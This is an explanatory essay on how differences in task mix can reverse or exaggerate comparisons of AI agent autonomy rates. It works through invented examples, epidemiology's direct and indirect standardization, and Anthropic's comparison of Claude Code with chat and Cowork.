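# How task mix distorts comparisons of AI agent autonomy rates

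## How task mix can reverse a comparison of autonomy rates

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, including its coding agent Claude Code, defines agents in roughly this way. It uses "autonomy" loosely to mean the degree to which an agent works independently of human direction and oversight. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug might approve every command before it runs, or let the agent work unattended. Autonomy depends on the model, the product built around it and the user's habits, so the same model can be highly autonomous in one setting and closely supervised in another.

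An autonomy rate is the share of sessions, actions or tasks in which the agent works without human involvement. What counts as involvement varies. Anthropic, for instance, looked at how often Claude Code users let the agent run with every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and by the 750th session the rate was over 40%. An autonomy rate doesn't measure outcomes, since an agent can work for an hour without interruption and produce code that nobody keeps.

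It is also an average over whatever people happened to ask for, and this makes comparisons treacherous. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic's researchers suspected, among other things, that the number of users had doubled by mid-February and that people back from their holidays had swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work tasks. Either change could shorten the stretches even if the agent and its users handled each kind of task exactly as before. (One way round the problem is to score the code that runs an agent without giving it any tasks, as *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes. Such a score has no task mix in it, but it is no record of what happens in use either.)

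### The crude rate as a weighted average

Suppose someone sorts all of a product's sessions by kind of task. Each kind is a stratum, and the autonomy rate within it is a stratum rate. The shares of the different kinds make up the task mix. The overall rate, with no adjustment for any of this, is the crude rate, and it equals

crude rate = sum over all strata of (task share × stratum rate)

This formula is exact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) derives it from the law of total probability. The crude rate therefore always lies between the lowest and highest stratum rates, and the task mix determines where.

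In this invented example, two coding agents, A and B, each handle 1,000 sessions of two kinds, quick edits and refactors. Quick edits are small changes, such as correcting an error message. Refactors restructure existing code without changing what it does, for example by splitting one huge file into several or replacing an old component everywhere a program uses it. A large refactor touches many files and gives a person many chances to step in. The table shows how many sessions finish without intervention.

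| | Quick edits | Large refactors | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 640 of 800 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Product B | 180 of 200 (90%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The formula gives A a crude rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% and B a crude rate of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. B is 10 points ahead on both quick edits and refactors but trails by 20 points overall. This is a Simpson's reversal, in which the overall comparison has the opposite direction from the comparison within each stratum. More data would not remove it, because multiplying every count in the table by 1,000 would leave every percentage unchanged.

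In a survey of university students by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% correctly answered that a higher proportion in both subgroups does not guarantee a higher proportion overall.

Task mix can exaggerate a gap as well as reverse it. If A and B trade mixes, so that B gets the 800 quick edits, B's crude rate becomes 80% and A's becomes 40%. The gap is now 40 points, although it is no more than 10 points in either stratum. The crude rates rank B ahead correctly but overstate its advantage by a factor of four. In 1987, the statisticians Good and Mittal used the name "amalgamation paradox" for the general case, in which the overall association is stronger or weaker than every association within the groups.

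### When a reversal can occur

In the invented example B's stratum rates are A's plus 10 points. So B's crude rate is whatever A's own rates would average on B's mix, plus 10 points. Subtracting that from A's crude rate leaves

A's overall lead = (difference in share of quick edits) × (difference between the two stratum rates) − (B's lead within each stratum)

which is 0.60 × 50 points − 10 points = 20 points. The 30 points that come from the mixes are the composition effect. The 10 points that come from the stratum rates are the within-task effect, and here the two pull in opposite directions. (If B's lead differed from one stratum to the other, the last term would be an average lead, and the weights for that average are a choice that methods of standardization have to make.)

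Three conditions for a reversal follow from the formula. The task mixes must differ, or the first factor is zero. The stratum rates must differ from each other, or the second factor is zero. The product of the two factors must also be larger than the gap within tasks, which is harder to meet when that gap is wide.

Equal mixes therefore rule out a reversal. Assigning tasks to products at random would produce nearly equal mixes in a large sample, which is one reason medical trials randomize. Unlike a difference in percentage points, however, the overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the subgroup odds ratios even when the mixes are identical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In one example, the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup and half as large in the pooled data.

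Whether task mix can reverse the comparison depends only on the stratum rates. Each product's crude rate must fall between its lowest and highest stratum rates, so if B's lowest were above A's highest, no pair of mixes could put A ahead. In the example, B's lowest rate (40%, on refactors) is below A's highest (80%, on quick edits), and whenever the ranges overlap like this, some pair of mixes produces a reversal.

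The more the rates differ between strata, the smaller the difference in mix needed to reverse a comparison, and vice versa. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* illustrates this with an imaginary university whose two departments, History and Geography, both hire women at a higher rate than men. In the first case, 55 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men apply to History, which hires almost nobody, and the rest apply to Geography, which hires almost everybody. The university hires 51 men and 50 women. In the second case, both departments hire nearly everyone who applies, but 95 of 100 women and only 5 of 100 men apply to the one that is slightly harder to get into. The university hires 98 men and 95 women.

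*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives a real example of such a reversal, taken from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, about Canadian families in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The reversal happened because families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived, compared with 6.1% of the English-speaking ones. These figures are average counts rather than percentages, but the arithmetic is the same, so a comparison of the average number of interventions per session could reverse in the same way.

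Task mix can also reverse a comparison of the same performer at two dates. Baseball batters seem to strike out more often than they used to, although they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this case and gives a possible explanation, which is that pitchers now throw a larger proportion of difficult pitches. Similarly, an agent's autonomy rate can fall even as the agent improves if its users give it a larger proportion of difficult tasks.

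### How far a change of mix can move the average

There is a simple limit on all this, and it is worth deriving because it often settles a dispute without any further data.

Hold the stratum rates fixed and change only the mix. Some strata gain share and others lose it. Since the shares always add up to 100%, total gains equal total losses; call that total *s*, the share of work that changes stratum. Every piece of work that moves leaves a stratum whose rate is no lower than the lowest and enters one whose rate is no higher than the highest. The most it can add to the average is its own size times the distance between those two rates. Adding up everything that moves gives

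change in the crude rate ≤ *s* × (highest stratum rate − lowest stratum rate)

and the same reasoning limits a fall. Between A's mix and B's, 60% of the work changes stratum and the rates span 50 points, so the mix can account for at most 30 points. With only two strata the limit is always reached exactly. With ten or twenty it is usually generous, since little of the work will jump from the very top to the very bottom.

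Suppose B leads by at least some gap *g* in every stratum. A's overall lead can then be no more than *s* times the range, minus *g*. Either product's range works, so the narrower one can be used. A can lead overall only if *s* times the range exceeds *g*, which in the invented example means the mixes must differ by more than 20% of the work. If A had 55% quick edits and B had 45%, the difference in mix would shift the comparison by only 5 points, and B would still lead, 62.5% to 57.5%. At 60% and 40%, the products would tie.

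A cruder version works even without published stratum rates. Because rates can differ by at most 100 points, task mix can account for at most 5 points of the gap between two products whose mixes differ in 5% of the work. For task mix to explain all of a 20-point gap, at least 20% of the work must differ in kind and the stratum rates must span at least 20 points. In practice, both figures would have to be well above 20, because the largest gap that task mix can produce is the two multiplied together.

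Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks through its public API, the interface other companies use to build their own products, and in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks. If a tenth of all actions moved from the simplest tasks to the most complex, overall human involvement would fall by 2 percentage points. Agents had more autonomy on the harder tasks, unlike in the invented example. Anthropic's researchers suggest that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users who grant agents more independence. Task difficulty alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a change in the mix will raise or lower the overall autonomy rate.

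The statistician Jerome Cornfield made a similar argument in 1959, after Ronald Fisher proposed that a genetic factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. *Confounding and Cornfield* (Schield, 2018) recounts his reply. Smokers were at least ten times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer. To produce a ratio that large by itself, the hidden factor would have to be more than ten times as common among smokers, but the association Fisher could point to had a ratio of only three. Cornfield used ratios and the limit above uses differences, but the same reasoning applies. A difference in tasks can explain a gap in autonomy rates only if it is large enough, so anyone who raises that objection should be able to say how much the tasks differed.

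The limit applies only to the measured strata. If B's "large refactors" are on average twice the size of A's, finer strata would show a larger difference in mix and perhaps a wider range of rates, and the composition effect could then exceed the limit calculated from the coarse table.

A randomly filled table of two products, two kinds of task and two results has exactly a 1 in 60 chance of showing an outright reversal, according to a proof reported in Wikipedia's *Simpson's paradox*. Shiffrin and colleagues, however, call the phenomenon very common and warn against dismissing it as rare, partly because they also count cases where merging the data strengthens an effect. The random table is also a poor model of agent data because people do not choose tools at random, and a product known for large jobs will attract more of them.

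### From Pearson to Blyth

Statisticians knew about this problem long before it had a name. In 1899, Karl Pearson and two colleagues found that a mixture of unlike groups can show a correlation that none of the groups has. Pearson calls such a correlation "spurious" in the passage reproduced on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*. In 1903 Udny Yule described the same effect for attributes that a thing either has or lacks.

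Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, has a hospital example in which 100 men and 100 women have a disease that kills 30% of the men and 60% of the women. Doctors try a new treatment on 80% of the men and 40% of the women. If the treatment has no effect, 48 of the 120 treated patients die (40%), as do 42 of the 80 untreated patients (52.5%). The treatment appears to cut mortality by 12.5 percentage points, but the whole difference is a composition effect, because the treated group has a larger share of men.

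In the best-known example from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, treated patients recover more often than untreated patients among men (about 61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), yet both have the same overall recovery rate, 50%. The association disappears in the combined data but doesn't reverse. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits the first true reversal to a logic textbook that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published in 1934. It used tuberculosis death rates from 1910, which were lower in Richmond than in New York among black residents and among white residents, but higher in Richmond for the two groups combined. Colin Blyth named the effect "Simpson's paradox" in 1972.

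### Why the arithmetic does not settle which comparison to trust

For one kind of decision, whether to move the same work from one agent to another, the stratum rates are the right guide and the crude rate is misleading. If a team moves its 1,000 sessions from A to B and B's stratum rates carry over, the number of sessions that finish unattended will rise from 700 to 800. Pearl states as a theorem that an action that raises the probability of a result in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Pearl argues that reversals feel impossible because people read the percentages as the effects of an action, when the percentages only describe who happened to use what.

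A manager who has to find people to watch over the agents is right to use the crude rates as they stand, because last month 300 of A's sessions needed somebody and 500 of B's did.

Sometimes the stratum rates are misleading, rather than the overall rate. Average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, while the average fell within every band of school grades. The averages within bands fell because schools had become more generous with high grades, so each band lost its best students to the band above, not because students had got worse. Similarly, if whoever sorts the sessions starts filing the easiest refactors under quick edits, the autonomy rates in both strata can drop even though no session has gone any differently.

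Simpson had already noticed that the sensible reading of a table depends on the story behind it. In his medical example, the separate groups gave the sensible reading, while in his example about a deck of cards, the combined table did. In 1981, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that the same numbers can call for opposite decisions in two different settings. Splitting the data more finely doesn't guarantee a final answer either. If dividing the sessions by task reverses a comparison, dividing them further by user experience might reverse it back, and the counts alone can't show where to stop.

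Whether to adjust for task mix depends on how each product came to have its tasks, which the table of sessions doesn't show. In a comparison of treatments for kidney stones, open surgery did better on small stones (93% success against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%), but worse overall (78% against 83%), because doctors tended to reserve it for large stones. The size of the stone was fixed before treatment, so it makes sense to compare the treatments separately for each size. If developers send their worst refactors to B because B can handle them, it likewise makes sense to compare A and B separately for each type of task. But if A gets its 800 quick edits by breaking large refactors into small pieces that need no supervision, the mix is a result of how A works, and adjusting for it would erase a real advantage.

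## How epidemiology standardizes death rates

Epidemiologists have dealt with the same problem for almost two centuries. They usually stratify by age, since age affects nearly every disease, and a population's age structure is the equivalent of a task mix.

Two Australian surveys from 2004–05 contain a clear reversal. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Survey* (2006) found that 12% of Indigenous Australians reported a long-term disease of the heart or circulation. In its *National Health Survey* (2006), the figure for the whole Australian population was 18%. But the rates by age look quite different:

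| Age | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 2% | 1% |
| 15–24 | 3% | 3% |
| 25–34 | 11% | 8% |
| 35–44 | 21% | 12% |
| 45–54 | 31% | 22% |
| 55 and over | 54% | 48% |
| All ages | 12% | 18% (whole population) |

Indigenous Australians had the higher rate in every age group over 24. The lower figures by age that people sometimes pair with the two overall rates, such as 42% against 33% in the oldest group, cover only high blood pressure. Indigenous people made up only 2.4% of the population, so leaving them out would barely change the 18%.

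The overall rate is lower for Indigenous Australians because their population is much younger. Their median age was 21, against 36 for other Australians. In 2001, 7% of Indigenous people were 55 or older, compared with 22% of non-Indigenous people, according to the bureau's *Older Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people*. After the bureau adjusted for age, the rates were 22% for Indigenous Australians and 17% for non-Indigenous Australians, so Indigenous Australians were 1.3 times as likely to report such a disease.

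The two standard ways to make this kind of adjustment both date from a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of districts by their inhabitants' average age at death. Four weeks later the actuary F. G. P. Neison replied that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, so a district with many children would have a low average age at death whatever its conditions. As Keiding and Clayton recount in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2014), Neison suggested either giving every district the age structure of London or applying one set of age-specific death rates to each district's own population.

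### Direct standardization

Neison's first idea is now called direct standardization. It keeps each population's own stratum rates and replaces its mix with a standard mix, which is the same for everyone:

directly standardized rate = sum over all strata of (standard share × stratum rate)

The standardized rate uses the same formula as the crude rate, but with the standard population's shares in place of the population's own. To apply it to AI agents, an analyst sorts each product's sessions into the same strata, calculates the autonomy rate in each, picks a standard mix, multiplies each rate by its stratum's standard share and adds up the results. Klein and Schoenborn point out in *Age adjustment using the 2000 projected U.S. population* that the method works for any event in a population, not only deaths.

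Take products A and B from the invented example, where A completes 80% of quick edits and 30% of large refactors without intervention, and B completes 90% and 40%. With a standard mix of half quick edits and half refactors,

A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The crude rates were 70% for A and 50% for B. Standardization puts B 10 points ahead, which is also its lead within each stratum.

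Any other standard mix would have given the same 10-point gap. With A's own mix as the standard, the rates are 70% and 80%, and with B's mix they are 40% and 50%. Switching between these standards moves both rates by 30 points, so A's 55% means very little by itself. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, similarly warn that age-adjusted death rates are useful only for comparing groups or following a trend. The crude rate measures the average risk in a real population.

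Comparisons over time can need age adjustment as much as comparisons between groups do. The crude American death rate rose from 852 to 880 per 100,000 between 1979 and 1995 because the population aged. At most ages, Americans became less likely to die, and the rate adjusted to the 1940 age structure fell from 577 to 504.

### Indirect standardization

The other method keeps each population's own mix and replaces its stratum rates with a set of reference rates. Multiplying the reference rates by the number of people in each stratum gives an expected total, and the result is a ratio:

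observed-to-expected ratio = observed total ÷ sum over all strata of (number in the stratum × reference rate)

When the events are deaths, epidemiologists call this the standardized mortality ratio, or SMR. Neison calculated one in 1851 for "persons of intemperate habits". He had records of 357 deaths among heavy drinkers. The general population's death rates would have produced 110, so the ratio was about 3.25.

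The reference rates for A and B can come from the two products' combined results, since there is no general population to take them from. Together, the products completed 820 of 1,000 quick edits (82%) and 380 of 1,000 refactors (38%) without intervention.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from quick edits | 800 × 82% = 656 | 200 × 82% = 164 |
| Expected from refactors | 200 × 38% = 76 | 800 × 38% = 304 |
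| Expected total | 732 | 468 |
| Observed total | 700 | 500 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.956 | 1.068 |

A had about 4% fewer unattended sessions than expected for its task mix, and B had about 7% more. The expected and observed totals are both 1,200. They always match when the reference rates come from pooling the products, so one product's ratio of observed to expected sessions can be above 1 only if another's is below 1.

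Direct standardization needs every product's rate in every stratum, while indirect standardization needs only a product's overall rate, its task mix and a set of reference rates, which can come from another source. If a company publishes its overall autonomy rate and a breakdown of its tasks, but not the autonomy rate for each task, only the indirect method works. English statisticians studying the falling birth rate in 1905 had a similar problem, because birth records left out the mother's age. They used the 1891 birth rates of Swedish women at each age to calculate how many births to expect in England.

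Direct and indirect standardization both compute a weighted sum of stratum rates, and they differ only in the source of the weights. *Indirect standardization* (Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang, 2026) therefore argues for dropping both names, which suggest a bigger difference. A's ratio of 0.956 is its crude rate of 70% divided by 73.2%, the average of the reference rates weighted by A's mix. The ratio therefore compares two directly standardized rates, with A's own mix as the standard.

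Their example of stomach cancer among men between 2013 and 2017 shows another reversal. The crude rate was slightly lower in Cali, Colombia (21.5 cases per 100,000 person-years) than in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia (22.9). But men aged 60 or over accounted for only about 10% of the person-years in Cali, compared with 24% in the German state. At the German age-specific rates, Cali would have had about 635 cases. It had 1,216, which gives a ratio of 1.91. Weighting by the German age structure instead gives 1.93. The choice of weights hardly matters here because Cali's rate was roughly two or three times the German one in every age group from 20 up. It can matter a great deal when the ratio between the two places' rates varies more from one group to another.

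### When the standard mix decides the winner

B beat A by the same margin on both kinds of task. Suppose instead that product C completes 90% of quick edits and 30% of refactors without intervention, while product D completes 80% and 50%. C is better at one kind of task and D at the other. If *w* is the share of quick edits in the standard mix, their standardized rates are

C: 30% + 60% × *w*

D: 50% + 30% × *w*

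C and D have equal rates of 70% when *w* is two thirds. With a standard mix of half quick edits, D leads 65% to 60%. With 80% quick edits, C leads 78% to 74%. Both calculations are correct, and neither result is truer unless there is some reason to care about one mix in particular. A team that knows what work it will hand over has such a reason and should use its own mix.

The choice of standard population can reverse a trend, as it did for American cancer deaths. Between 1979 and 1995, the cancer death rate fell by a third among people under 25 and by a fifth among those aged 25 to 64, but rose by 15% among people 65 and over. When Anderson and Rosenberg standardized the national rate, it fell by 0.7% with the 1940 age structure but rose by 3.8% with the projected age structure of 2000, which gives nearly twice as much weight to the oldest group.

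The choice of standard can also change the size of a gap without reversing it. In 1995 the age-adjusted death rate of black Americans was 1.6 times that of white Americans on the 1940 standard and 1.4 times on the 2000 standard. The ratio is smaller on the 2000 standard because that standard gives more weight to people aged 65 and over, among whom the ratio was only 1.1, compared with about 2 in the younger age groups.

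Sometimes it is best not to standardize. The Australian survey also asked about ear and hearing problems, which 10% of Indigenous children had, compared with 3% of other children. Among people aged 55 and over, the rate was lower for Indigenous people, at 27% compared with 30%. The Australian Bureau of Statistics judged that an age-standardized comparison would not be valid when rates vary so differently with age, so it published the rates by age group instead. An analyst comparing C with D could similarly report a separate rate for each kind of task. That is easy with two kinds of task but becomes cumbersome with fifty.

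### How health agencies choose a standard

Health agencies have mostly agreed on a standard population and published it. England's Registrar-General began routine direct standardization in 1883, using the 1881 census. Countries found it harder to agree with each other, and the International Statistical Institute debated the best international standard over several of its biennial sessions.

From 1943, the main American standard was the 1940 population, scaled to a million people. By the 1990s, federal and state agencies were using at least three standards, so state officials had to produce several versions of the same statistics. A workshop in 1991 recommended keeping the 1940 population. A second workshop in 1997 found no compelling technical reason to change, but concluded that a single, more current standard would serve the public better. The projected 2000 population became the standard,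 starting with deaths in 1999.

Switching to a new standard population raised the age-adjusted death rate for 1995 from 504 to 919 per 100,000, even though the number of deaths hadn't changed. Older published rates couldn't be compared with new ones until someone recalculated them. This is a good reason to choose a standard carefully and then keep it. Fixing the standard before the results come in also prevents anyone from choosing a task mix that favors their own product.

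Anderson and Rosenberg concede that the choice of standard population is to some extent arbitrary. The usual guidance is only that the standard shouldn't be abnormal compared with the populations being studied. In 1915 Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher tried to avoid the choice by calculating the weights that made the difference between two populations most statistically significant. Some of the weights were negative, and they called these "irrational".

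The half-and-half standard for A and B gives every stratum equal weight. Yule discussed the same idea for death rates in a 1934 paper, using a simple average over all the age groups. Equal weights are reasonable for age because every group can span the same number of years. But kinds of task have no natural width, so the result depends on how someone divides them. If "large refactors" is split into two kinds, and A completes 30% of each without intervention, refactors now get two thirds of the total weight, and A's standardized rate drops from 55% to about 47% even though its performance hasn't changed.

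### Why observed-to-expected ratios can't be ranked

Indirect standardization seems to avoid the problem, since nobody has to choose a standard mix. In fact it gives every product a different one.

Suppose the reference rates are 80% for quick edits and 40% for refactors. Products E and F are identical in use. Both complete 80% of quick edits and 60% of refactors without intervention, but 90% of E's sessions are quick edits, compared with 10% of F's. For every 100 sessions:

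| | Product E | Product F |
|---|---|---|
| Quick edits and refactors | 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 |
| Observed | 72 + 6 = 78 | 8 + 54 = 62 |
| Expected | 72 + 4 = 76 | 8 + 36 = 44 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.03 | 1.41 |

F appears to be far ahead of E, and the whole difference comes from the task mix, which the method was supposed to remove.

The ratio is an average of the ratios within the strata, weighted by expected counts. Both products match the reference on quick edits (a ratio of 1) and exceed it by half on refactors (a ratio of 1.5). Refactors get 4/76, or about 5%, of the weight for E and 36/44, or about 82%, for F. Each result is fair as a comparison with the reference. F had 41% more unattended sessions than the reference rates would produce on F's tasks. But comparing the two results with each other is a mistake, because they weight the task types differently.

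Even the ratios for A and B can't be reliably compared by dividing one by the other. Dividing B's 1.068 by A's 0.956 gives 1.12, which suggests that B's autonomy rate is 12% higher than A's on the same work. But B's rate is 12.5% higher on quick edits (90% against 80%) and 33% higher on refactors (40% against 30%), so no average of the two can be as low as 12%. The direct method gives rates of 65% for B and 55% for A, which makes B's 18% higher. Part of the problem is that A supplied 80% of the quick edits in the pooled rates and B supplied 80% of the refactors, so each product is mostly compared with its own record.

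In 1934, Yule argued that the ratio of two populations' mortality indices should be a legitimate comparison between them. Direct standardization meets this requirement as long as both populations use the same standard. Indirect standardization doesn't, and Yule called it "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

Ranking the ratios is safe in two situations. The first is when the products have the same task mix, and therefore the same weights. The second is when each product's rate is the same multiple of the reference rate in every stratum, because then the weights make no difference, as Yule also noted. This second condition is often roughly plausible for deaths, since a dangerous occupation might double the risk at most ages. It is much less plausible for autonomy rates. F's rate on refactors is 1.5 times the reference, but the same multiple on quick edits would give an impossible rate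 of 120%.

A hospital that takes in the sickest patients will have more deaths, so regulators and researchers adjust for "case mix", the kinds of patient each hospital treats. The standardized mortality ratio is one of the most common ways to do this, according to *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (2021). Instead of using a table of strata, analysts often fit a logistic regression, a statistical model that uses characteristics such as age and diagnosis to estimate each patient's probability of dying. They then add up the probabilities to get each hospital's expected deaths. The same could be done with agent sessions and their characteristics.

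A regression can handle many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as the number of files a task touches, but it doesn't make the ratios comparable, because the weights still come from each hospital's own patients. *Direct risk standardisation* (2013) shows that the regression and the table of strata give identical answers if the reference rates come from the pooled data and the model includes every interaction between the characteristics. As a remedy, it proposes a form of direct standardization that can handle complex models.

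So a hospital's ratio shows whether more of its patients died than would have died at an average hospital treating the same patients. Comparing two hospitals' ratios is not a reliable way to tell which is safer, although league tables encourage that comparison.

### Adjusted percentages above 100%

People tend to find a ratio such as 1.41 harder to read than a percentage, so statistical offices often convert it back into a rate:

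indirectly standardized rate = crude rate of the reference population × observed-to-expected ratio

Suppose the reference population in the last example had 90% quick edits. Its crude rate would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, and F's adjusted autonomy rate would be 76% × 1.41 = 107%. Direct standardization on the same mix gives F a rate of 78%. A directly standardized rate always falls between 0% and 100% because it is an average of rates that all do.

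The conversion wrongly assumes that F would beat the reference by 41% on any task mix. F's advantage is all in refactors, and the reference mix has few of them. An adjusted rate of 95% obtained this way would be possible but just as unreliable, and readers would be much less likely to question it.

The indirect method also gives a different answer if we count interventions instead of autonomous sessions. F needed intervention in 38 of every 100 sessions, while the reference rates predict 56, so its ratio for interventions is 0.68. Multiplying this by the reference population's crude intervention rate of 24% gives 16%, which implies an autonomy rate of 84% instead of 107%. With the direct method, the two rates always add up to 100%, and here they are 22% for interventions and 78% for autonomy.

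Epidemiologists rarely notice this, because death rates are so low that even tripling one leaves it far below 100%. Autonomy rates are often high enough for it to matter. Yule thought converting the ratio into a rate was "really superfluous" even for deaths, and for autonomy it is better to report the ratio itself.

### Small strata and sampling error

The direct method can be a poor choice even when the stratum rates are available, because the standard mix may put a lot of weight on a stratum in which a product has hardly any sessions. Woods and Russell favored the method whenever those rates were available in their early textbook of medical statistics, according to *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics*.

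If sessions are independent of each other, the variance of a directly standardized percentage is

variance = sum over all strata of (standard share² × stratum rate × (1 − stratum rate) ÷ number of sessions in the stratum)

and the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is its square root. (Anderson and Rosenberg use a version for deaths, in which the rate squared divided by the number of deaths replaces everything after the standard share.) For A, on the half-and-half standard, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. For B it is 1.4. The standard error of the gap between them is 2.2 points, so a lead of 10 points is very unlikely to be chance.

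If only 20 of A's 1,000 sessions had been refactors, with the same rates of 80% and 30%, the standardized rate would still be 55%, but its standard error would be 5.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the crude rate. Over 98% of the standardized rate's variance would come from those 20 sessions. If one more of them had run unattended, the standardized rate would rise by 2.5 points, as much as if 49 more quick edits had. B's lead of 10 points would be less than twice its standard error and could plausibly be luck. Standard errors are usually even larger in real data, because sessions by the same user tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent sessions.

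*Comparison of Suicide Rates Among US Veteran and Nonveteran Populations* (2023) shows that direct standardization to the American population gives great weight to the few young women among veterans, because veterans are mostly men and are older than that population. It would have taken more than 50 additional suicides by male veterans over 75 to move the adjusted ratio as much as one additional suicide by a female veteran under 34. The study points out that indirect standardization counts every veteran's suicide equally.

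It also gives steadier results. With 20 refactors, and the pooled rates of 82% and 38% taken as fixed, A's observed-to-expected ratio is 0.974 with a standard error of 0.016, or 1.6%. The standard error of the direct rate is more than 9% of the rate itself. (The usual shortcut for the standard error of an SMR, the square root of the observed total divided by the expected total, would give 0.035 here. It assumes that the events are rare, and for autonomy rates near 80% it overstates the error by a factor of two.)

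This is why the indirect method is still used despite Yule's verdict. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the government's health statistics agency, used it to compare Indigenous and other Australians because the Indigenous population is fairly small and its age-specific rates might be unstable. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which had a survey of more than 10,000 Indigenous people, used the direct method. *Beyond standardized mortality ratios* (2020) describes the indirect method as the most popular one, and researchers commonly use it to compare small areas with the population around them. Their estimates are more precise but less comparable between areas, which matters little when each area is compared only with the reference population.

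The sampling error also limits how finely anyone can divide the data, but dividing it too coarsely can give a misleading result. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard studied the 341 deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. He would have expected 301 deaths if the doctors had died at the same rates as Danish men of the same ages. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was therefore 1.13, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But a third of the doctors' years at risk were in Copenhagen, where people died younger. When Westergaard used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the ratio fell to 0.87, which made doctors look healthier than other men in the same areas.

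Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. With direct standardization this soon becomes impractical, because each division leaves fewer cases in every stratum. The indirect method allows more divisions because only the reference rates have to be reliable in each stratum, and those can come from a much larger population. Westergaard could split the doctors he studied by both age and district because the reference rates came from the rest of Denmark.

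## Why Claude Code shows more autonomy than chat and Cowork

In the invented example, product A's overall lead came entirely from its task mix and hid a real disadvantage. In a comparison that Anthropic published in June 2026, task mix instead made a real lead look larger. The company compared Claude Code with a combined group of the Claude chat app and Cowork, an agent that people mostly use for office work. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude averaged 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more there when they asked for the same kinds of output, and the other third came from the different mix of outputs.

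### How a classifier scores autonomy

The comparison is part of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude reads the anonymized transcripts and answers set questions about them. In one answer, it rates how much autonomy it had, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Another classifier labels the main thing each conversation produced, such as a translation, a script or a website, using a list of more than 30 output types, which are the strata. It found such an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations.

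The score is not an autonomy rate. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced it as a measure of how far users leave decisions to Claude. A request to translate a paragraph into French can run from start to finish without a person, but it gets a low score because there is little to decide. The two ideas can even rank products in opposite orders. In November 2025, three quarters of the interactions on Anthropic's public API were automated, meaning that someone handed over a task with little further input, compared with less than half of the conversations in the Claude app. Yet the app's users gave Claude more autonomy on average. (Some of this may come from the data, because the API sample contained single prompts and responses and the app sample contained whole conversations.)

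Autonomy varies a lot with the type of output. Calculations, translations and answers to simple questions score lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations score highest because they involve so many choices. Chat and Cowork produce more explanations than Claude Code does, and only about a sixth of their conversations produce code or other technical work. We would therefore expect the overall averages to differ even if, for each type of output, people delegated as much in chat and Cowork as in Claude Code.

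Users usually delegated more to Claude Code than to chat and Cowork, even for the same type of output. Its average autonomy score was higher in 26 of the 31 output types that Anthropic compared, and 0.53 points higher for scripts and code snippets.

### Splitting a gap between two averages

The standard way to divide such a gap comes from demography. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published general formulas for splitting the gap between two rates into the equivalents of the composition effect and the within-task effect. For products A and B, they are

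composition effect = sum over all strata of (A's share − B's share) × (average of the two stratum rates)

within-task effect = sum over all strata of (average of the two shares) × (A's stratum rate − B's stratum rate)

The two effects always add up to the whole gap. If you multiply out the brackets for any stratum, the terms that combine one product's share with the other's rate cancel, leaving A's share times A's rate minus B's share times B's rate.

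| | Difference in share | Average rate | Composition effect | Average share | Difference in rate | Within-task effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick edits | +60% | 85% | +51 points | 50% | −10 points | −5 points |
| Large refactors | −60% | 35% | −21 points | 50% | −10 points | −5 points |
| Total | | | +30 points | | | −10 points |

The totals match the earlier split of A's 20-point lead. In the composition column, only the total is meaningful. Adding 10 points to every rate would change the +51 entry to +57 and the −21 entry to −27 but leave the total at 30, so it would be wrong to say quick edits "account for" 51 points of A's lead.

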